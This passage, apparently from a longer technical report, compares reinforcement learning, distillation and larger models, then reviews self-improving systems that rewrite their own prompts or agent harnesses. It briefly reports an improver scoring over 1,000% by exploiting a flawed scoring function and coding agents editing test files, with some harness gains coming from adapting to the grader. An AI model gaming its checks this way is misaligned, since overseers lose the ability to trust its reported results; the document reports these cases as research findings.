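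The order on MATH-500 did reverse, however, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's RL-trained model and the DAPO model both scored 91.6% in their respective evaluations. The order reversed because the distilled model scored 94.3% in DeepSeek's evaluation but only 90.2% in the later one.

Two differences in the evaluations could have lowered it. Javaheri and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed 32,768. The mathematics examples that the distilled model learned from averaged about 6,100 tokens, so the shorter cap could have cut off some of its answers. Javaheri and colleagues also took the most likely token at every step, which Guo and colleagues had avoided because it made long-reasoning models repeat themselves more. Javaheri and colleagues don't report how often the cap cut off either model's answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

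The models differed by only 1.4 points on MATH-500, or seven problems. RL may well have produced the better model for short answers to moderately hard questions. But the comparison is no reason to doubt that the distilled model is much better on AIME when it can reason at length.

### When a larger model is the cheaper choice

Long reasoning takes more compute both to train and to run. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) asked whether that compute would be better used to fine-tune a larger model to answer without long reasoning. They had one teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one kind of answer or the other. The answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times as long as those without.

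At equal size, reasoning usually won. These are the average scores after training on 1.3 million general examples:

| Student | Open-ended mathematics: ordinary | With reasoning | General multiple choice: ordinary | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

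At equal training compute, the larger ordinary model was usually the better choice. On general multiple choice, a 7B ordinary model scored slightly higher than a 3B reasoning model with a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, the same 7B model roughly matched a 1.5B reasoning model that took 1.6 times as much compute to train.

Reasoning models became competitive on open-ended tasks from about 7 billion parameters. The evidence for this is weaker because the largest ordinary run used a 14B model. Training a 7B model on reasoning answers, which are at least five times as long, takes roughly 2.5 times the compute of that run, so the comparison depends partly on extrapolating a fitted curve.

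The smallest models sometimes got worse when they were trained to reason. After training on mathematical examples, the 0.5B model scored 9.2 on open-ended mathematics with reasoning and 14.5 without it. The small models often repeated the problem or followed dead ends. At every size, wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, so a weak base model uses more compute for each correct answer.

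Training on a mixture of ordinary answers and reasoning can save much of the compute. Boizard and colleagues trained some models on ordinary answers first and used reasoning for only the last 25% of the examples, which gave most of the improvement on open-ended mathematics.

These results apply to choosing among models that someone else has already pretrained. A developer who downloads a 7B model instead of a 3B one pays for the extra fine-tuning but not the extra pretraining. A company that has to pretrain the larger model pays for both, which costs much more. The experiment also used distillation throughout, so it doesn't show how RL would compare with using a larger model.

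### Measuring RL in units of pretraining

A company that pays for both pretraining and RL can compare them by estimating how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement as RL. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) used this measure, the compute-equivalent gain, for improvements made after pretraining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 40 before RL and 56 after it, and that a model from the same family with ten times the pretraining compute scores 56 without RL. The compute-equivalent gain from RL is then 10. If the RL run used 5% as much compute as the smaller model's pretraining, reaching 56 with RL took far less compute than reaching it with more pretraining.

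This number includes only training. If RL saves training compute but makes the model write 20 times as many tokens per answer, the model takes more compute every time someone uses it.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to separate the effect of RL training from that of longer answers. They compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which they took to be its base. Sonnet 3.7 did better than the older model even with its reasoning mode off, and they credited that improvement to RL training. They credited the further improvement with reasoning on to longer answers. Each improvement was about half of the total. But they noted that even with reasoning off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of the improvement credited to RL training may also come from length.

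The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this using the same data. He drew a line relating Sonnet 3.7's score to the logarithm of the tokens it used, then measured how far below that line the older model scored at its own answer length. That distance is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers, up to 30 times as long.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
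|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The exact shares are uncertain because they come from one pair of models and assume a straight line, which can't be right near 0% or 100%. This matters most for the AIME row. If Anthropic also improved the base model between the two versions, some of the gain at equal length isn't due to RL, and the share from longer answers would be even higher.

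Ord's split is a good guide to where the costs fall, but it doesn't show that longer answers would have helped without RL. It adds RL first and length second, and that order affects how much credit each gets, as it did with a base and a loop. Extra tokens do little for a model that hasn't learned to use them. When Guo and colleagues took a vote over 64 answers to each AIME problem from GPT-4o, an older model without long reasoning, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting isn't the same as one long chain of reasoning, but the result suggests that most of the 45 points in the last row needed both RL and length.

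### Information per unit of compute

Ord also argues that RL is an inefficient way to teach a model, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Specifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from context, so Ord estimates that the model learns about 3 bits per token for most of training. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole answer and then learns at most 1 bit. If the answer takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent working on a long task, it may be closer to a millionth of a bit per token.

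R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers carried at most 5.3 million bits about which final answers were correct, less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits. Per GPU-hour, pretraining supplied roughly 300,000 times as much information.

AIME scores rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL, even though RL supplied very few of those bits, so the bit counts are a poor measure of contributions to capability. Ord accepts that the figures are only upper limits on what a model can learn, and that some information is far more useful than the rest. Whether an answer was correct is always relevant to the task, whereas a lot of web text is of little value. Rewards for partial success could also carry more than one bit.

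Critics have gone further, arguing that RL may mostly teach rules such as when to abandon a failing approach. A model stores an enormous number of facts, such as which town a bakery is in, but a rule like this takes little information and can help with thousands of problems.

Measuring each stage by the logarithm of its improvement in success rate also favours pretraining just as strongly, and has the same difficulty. In an invented example, random text solves a task with probability $10^{-50}$, pretraining raises this to 1%, and RL raises it to 80%. Pretraining then contributes about 159 bits and RL only about 6, even though RL makes the model reliable enough to use.

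If RL were thousands of times less useful per GPU-hour than pretraining, companies would have no reason to spend much on it. They should move compute between the two stages until another hour is worth about the same in either. Their spending on RL is therefore evidence that it is currently worth the compute it uses, but it doesn't show how much each stage contributes in total. After trillions of tokens, an extra hour of pretraining may add little even though the earlier hours were essential.

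The information argument is more convincing as an explanation of why distillation takes little compute. A teacher can give the student a target for every token, so the student learns much more from each answer than it would from a single reward. That fits the tenfold saving in compute in the Qwen3 experiment. However, distillation needs a teacher that already has the skill, so a company trying to go beyond the best existing model may have to train with rewards, which is less efficient.

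Ord guesses that RL's low information content will make its gains narrower. RL would greatly improve the tasks it trained on, without the unplanned improvements in other areas that came with larger pretraining runs. R1-Zero's results give this some support. Its training covered mainly mathematics, competition programming, science and logic. It scored 88.8% on MMLU, compared with 87.1% for its base model, but fell from 58.6% to 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions. On real software repairs, which got little RL training, it scored 43.2%, about the same as the ordinary chat model's 42.0%.

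However, R1-Zero scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while its base model scored 20.1%, although the RL training included no questions of that kind. RL is unlikely to have taught the model those facts, but it may have improved the model's ability to recall facts it had already learned or to state its answers clearly.

### What the published figures leave open

DeepSeek's 3.75% figure is old and covers a single model, so there is no reason to apply it to the strongest models of 2026. Outside observers guess that RL takes around 20% of those models' training compute, and some think it could be more than half, but no published budgets support these guesses. Post-training took about 16% of Olmo 3's training time, but time isn't a reliable measure of compute.

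The size of new pretraining runs is just as hard to establish for closed models. Ord wrote in October 2025 that pretraining compute had barely grown since GPT-4, except for GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much. Even if he is right, RL may not have produced all the progress since, because a company can improve a base model with better data or a better network design while using the same compute.

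Suppose a company's model scores 50 and its successor scores 70, after changes to the base, the data and the RL procedure. With the new RL, the old base might have scored 68, which would make the self-improvement loop responsible for most of the gain, or it might have scored only 52. The two published scores don't show which. To find out, the company would have to run the new RL on the old base, and ideally the old RL on the new one, and test each model with the same number of tokens per answer.

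R1-Zero, R1 and DeepSeek's chat model are useful to compare because they share a base, which removes differences in pretraining. The data and procedure used after pretraining can still differ.

A base model may also contain the results of earlier self-improvement. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on data that included answers by OpenAI's models, and much of the text used to pretrain K2-Horizon was synthetic. When solutions that one model found through RL enter the next model's pretraining data, the next base model starts with a higher score and its own RL has less to add. Anyone comparing the new model's scores before and after RL would then credit pretraining with gains that first came from the earlier model's RL.

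## Systems that revise the prompts and code around a fixed model

Comparing an old and a new base model under an old and a new RL procedure takes several expensive training runs. A similar comparison is much cheaper when the self-improvement loop revises only the harness and leaves the model's weights fixed. The harness (also called a scaffold) is the program that gives a model working as an agent its instructions, tools and memory and decides what happens after each step. The loop tests each revised harness and keeps it if it works better. Researchers can then test the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses without any training.

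The model often has two jobs in such a loop, doing the tasks and rewriting the harness. A better model could help with either.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

An early version is the Self-Taught Optimizer of Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. It starts with a short program called an improver, which takes some code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, it can work on itself:

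$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L)$$

$L$ is the language model, $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, and $\hat u$ is the score of an improver. In each round:

1. The current improver asks the model for new versions of the improver's own code.
2. Each new version tries to improve the solutions to some sample tasks.
3. The version whose solutions score highest on average becomes the next improver.

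The main task was to work out which bits of a string determine its label when some of the labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose over the first three rounds, but with GPT-3.5 it fell, and only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. The open model Mixtral also got worse. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65% against 61%, so the starting score did not predict which model could improve its own harness. GPT-3.5 usually proposed reasonable ideas but wrote code that was too simple or wrong.

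One of GPT-4's improvers also beat the original on five new tasks, by 1.5 to 54 points. These tests all used GPT-4, so they show transfer between tasks but not between models. The scoring function also needed care, since one improver reached an "accuracy" of over 1,000% by producing solutions that returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement,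 which the parent makes in a copy of its own code. A new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of smaller programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. The researchers also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

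| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The system still achieved about 60% of the gain when the starting agent made every change, so most of the improvement didn't depend on agents becoming better at modifying agents. The archive mattered more, because without it a single bad change could harm every later version. But the full system took two weeks and cost about $22,000 per run on SWE-bench, while the versions without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, so these comparisons aren't at equal cost.

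The search also produced an agent roughly as good as one people had already built. The open-source agent OpenHands scored 51% with the same model on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks.

### Running the discovered agents with other models

Zhang and colleagues then ran other models in the starting harness and in the best harness found by search. They had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the SWE-bench search and had tested agents with OpenAI's o3-mini in the Polyglot search. The Polyglot figures here come from the full benchmark.

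| Test and model | Starting harness (%) | Discovered harness (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in search) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in search) | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 1.2 |

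On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model added nothing in the starting harness but 9.5 points in the discovered one, so the better model and the better harness added more together than the sum of their separate gains. On Polyglot, their gains overlapped almost completely. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 21.4 points, more than the whole search did, and the discovered harness then added only 1.2. The two benchmarks may differ because the starting agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it, which is a bigger handicap in a large code repository than in Polyglot's mostly single-file tasks.

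Later systems changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of its own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

The harnesses these systems produce usually keep some of their value when the model changes. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), harnesses from a search with Qwen3.6 remained useful with quite different models, as did those from the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Harnesses from *FreeEvolve* (2026) kept an average gain of 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) swapped harnesses between two models and reports only that some of the improvements carried over. A stronger model can therefore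 benefit from a harness that a weaker one helped to find, though the benefit nearly vanished in the Polyglot results.

### Models that revise their own prompts

The prompt is the simplest thing to revise. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) tested how well models do this. A model read ten graded attempts by gpt-oss-20b and wrote a prompt to help gpt-oss-20b do better. It then read ten attempts made with that prompt and revised the prompt. The prompt writers were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL training in prompt writing. The tasks were puzzles, hard reasoning problems and planning how to stack blocks.

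Writers gained at most 3 points from revising their own prompts, except that the untrained Qwen model gained about 9 on block stacking, where its first prompts were weak. One of those ten prompts was unusable and scored zero, which may explain part of the gain. The experiment had only one round of revision, so it provides little evidence about longer loops.

Training the writer helped much more. On the puzzles, first drafts by the trained Qwen model raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 16.8 points, versus 5.5 for the untrained model. The trained model also beat both much larger writers on two of the three benchmarks, though Claude Opus 5 remained well ahead on block stacking.

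This skill transferred unevenly. When the trained model wrote new prompts for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, the average gain was 12.3 points. For four models outside that family, the average change ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.2.

### The same loop with different models

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, ran one loop with three models on software repairs in eight programming languages. Each model revised its own harness over three rounds, using 20 tasks per language, and the researchers tested the result on other tasks. They also tested mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness written by people. These are averages over the eight languages:

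| Model | Minimal harness (%) | After the loop (%) | mini-SWE-agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 75 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36 | 55 | 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33 | 35 | 36 |

The model with the lowest starting score ended with the highest, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from 10 points to 40. Anyone choosing a model by its score in the minimal harness would have picked the wrong one. Using the minimal harness as the baseline also overstates the loop's benefit. Compared with mini-SWE-agent, the loop scored 18 points higher for Haiku, 3 points higher for DeepSeek and slightly lower for GPT-5-mini.

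Most of the gain came from preventing avoidable mistakes. Agents often edited a project's test files, which clashed with the grader's own tests, so even a correct repair scored zero. With the minimal harness, agents had made such an edit on 81% of the 256 test problems where a revised harness did better. The loop's main contribution was often a rule against editing test files. GPT-5-mini rarely edited them. It mostly failed to find the faulty code or write a correct repair, which no rule could fix.

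Yang and colleagues found no case in which the new harness let the model make a repair it couldn't otherwise have made. This resembles sharpening, since the model already had the ability. The rule about test files also matters more under this benchmark's grading than it would in ordinary software work, so some of the gain comes from adapting to the grader.

They also varied the editor, the model that rewrote the harness, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the programming tasks in Go. The score rose from 18.5% to 34.2% with a 20-billion-parameter editor and to 35.6% with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weak editor was enough here, unlike in the Self-Taught Optimizer, perhaps because this loop gave the editor a detailed diagnosis of each failure. The result covers only Go.

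### A better harness or a better model

When the harness and the model are both already good, replacing the model often adds more than revising the harness. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from outside the test benchmarks to develop rules for when the harness should step in with advice. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks, revising the same lightweight harness in this way added 3.9 points for GLM-5.3 Flash (63.4% to 67.3%), 3.5 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 3.2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (73.2% to 76.4%). Replacing the GLM model with the DeepSeek one in the original harness added 9.8 points.

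With the new harness, the DeepSeek model outscored GPT-6 Astra, which got 74.0% with the plain harness. The difference is only about three tasks, and GPT-6 Astra didn't get a revised harness of its own.

Xia and colleagues explain why strong models gain less. If a model succeeds on a share $p_0$ of tasks, and the new harness fixes a share $r$ of its failures and breaks a share $q$ of its successes, the gain is

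$$\Delta=(1-p_0)\,r-p_0\,q$$

For the DeepSeek model, their results imply that $r$ is about 0.49 and $q$ about 0.13, which gives a gain of about 3 points. With the same $r$ and $q$, a model that started at 20% would gain 36 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's large gains may therefore owe a lot to its low starting scores. (Some results would also change if the same agent simply tried again, so these rates overstate the harness's effect in both directions.)

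Studies comparing many agents disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the variation in coding ability to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to the pairing of the two. Its analysis used models and harnesses that each appeared in at least two combinations. In *DeltaScience* (2026), which tests agents on scientific problems, changing the harness added 11.0 points, while changing the model added only 5 to 6. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that harnesses caused 7.8 times as much variance as models on long coding tasks.

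The split depends on what is being compared, as it does between a base model and an improvement loop. In the last of these studies, the variance between models implies a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so the models scored almost the same. The 81% figure comes from a wider mix of agents.

### Search costs and test tasks

A harness search tries many versions of a harness on many tasks, and those attempts could instead go directly to solving the tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two uses of attempts at equal budgets on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Each method got five rounds or attempts, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

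Without access to the tasks' tests, the three models averaged 68.2% with the original harness. Sampling five answers and letting the model choose the best raised the average to 72.3%, while revising the harness lowered it to 67.4%. With access to the tests, five attempts solved 82.0% of tasks with the original harness and 79.0% with revised ones. Retrying after seeing what went wrong, with the harness unchanged, solved the most tasks, at 87.1%.

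A revised harness could still be worthwhile if people use it on many later tasks, because extra sampling takes additional compute on every task. But its advantage on a single attempt was small even with access to the tests: 3.1 points for Opus 4.6, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for GPT-5.4 mini. Replacing GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.4 added 19 points.

Even these small gains may be overstated, because the search used the same tasks as the final test. When Wang and colleagues used separate tasks for the search and the test, the improvements generalised only to a limited extent. The Darwin Gödel Machine similarly gained 24 points on the Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark, which includes those tasks. Some of its improvements were general, however, since the agent it found using SWE-bench tasks scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score.

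A search can also make a strong agent worse on new tasks. When Xia and colleagues ran an earlier method, Meta-Harness, on their source tasks, the resulting harness lowered the DeepSeek model's score on DeepSWE by 4.1 points. Their own method lowered the score by 3.2 points with 25 source tasks but raised it by 3.2 points with 100.

Long games were an exception. At equal budgets, revising the harness separately for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and by 11% on another set of games. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit this loop because they leave a lot of room for improvement, require agents to adapt to unfamiliar rules, and give detailed feedback along the way.
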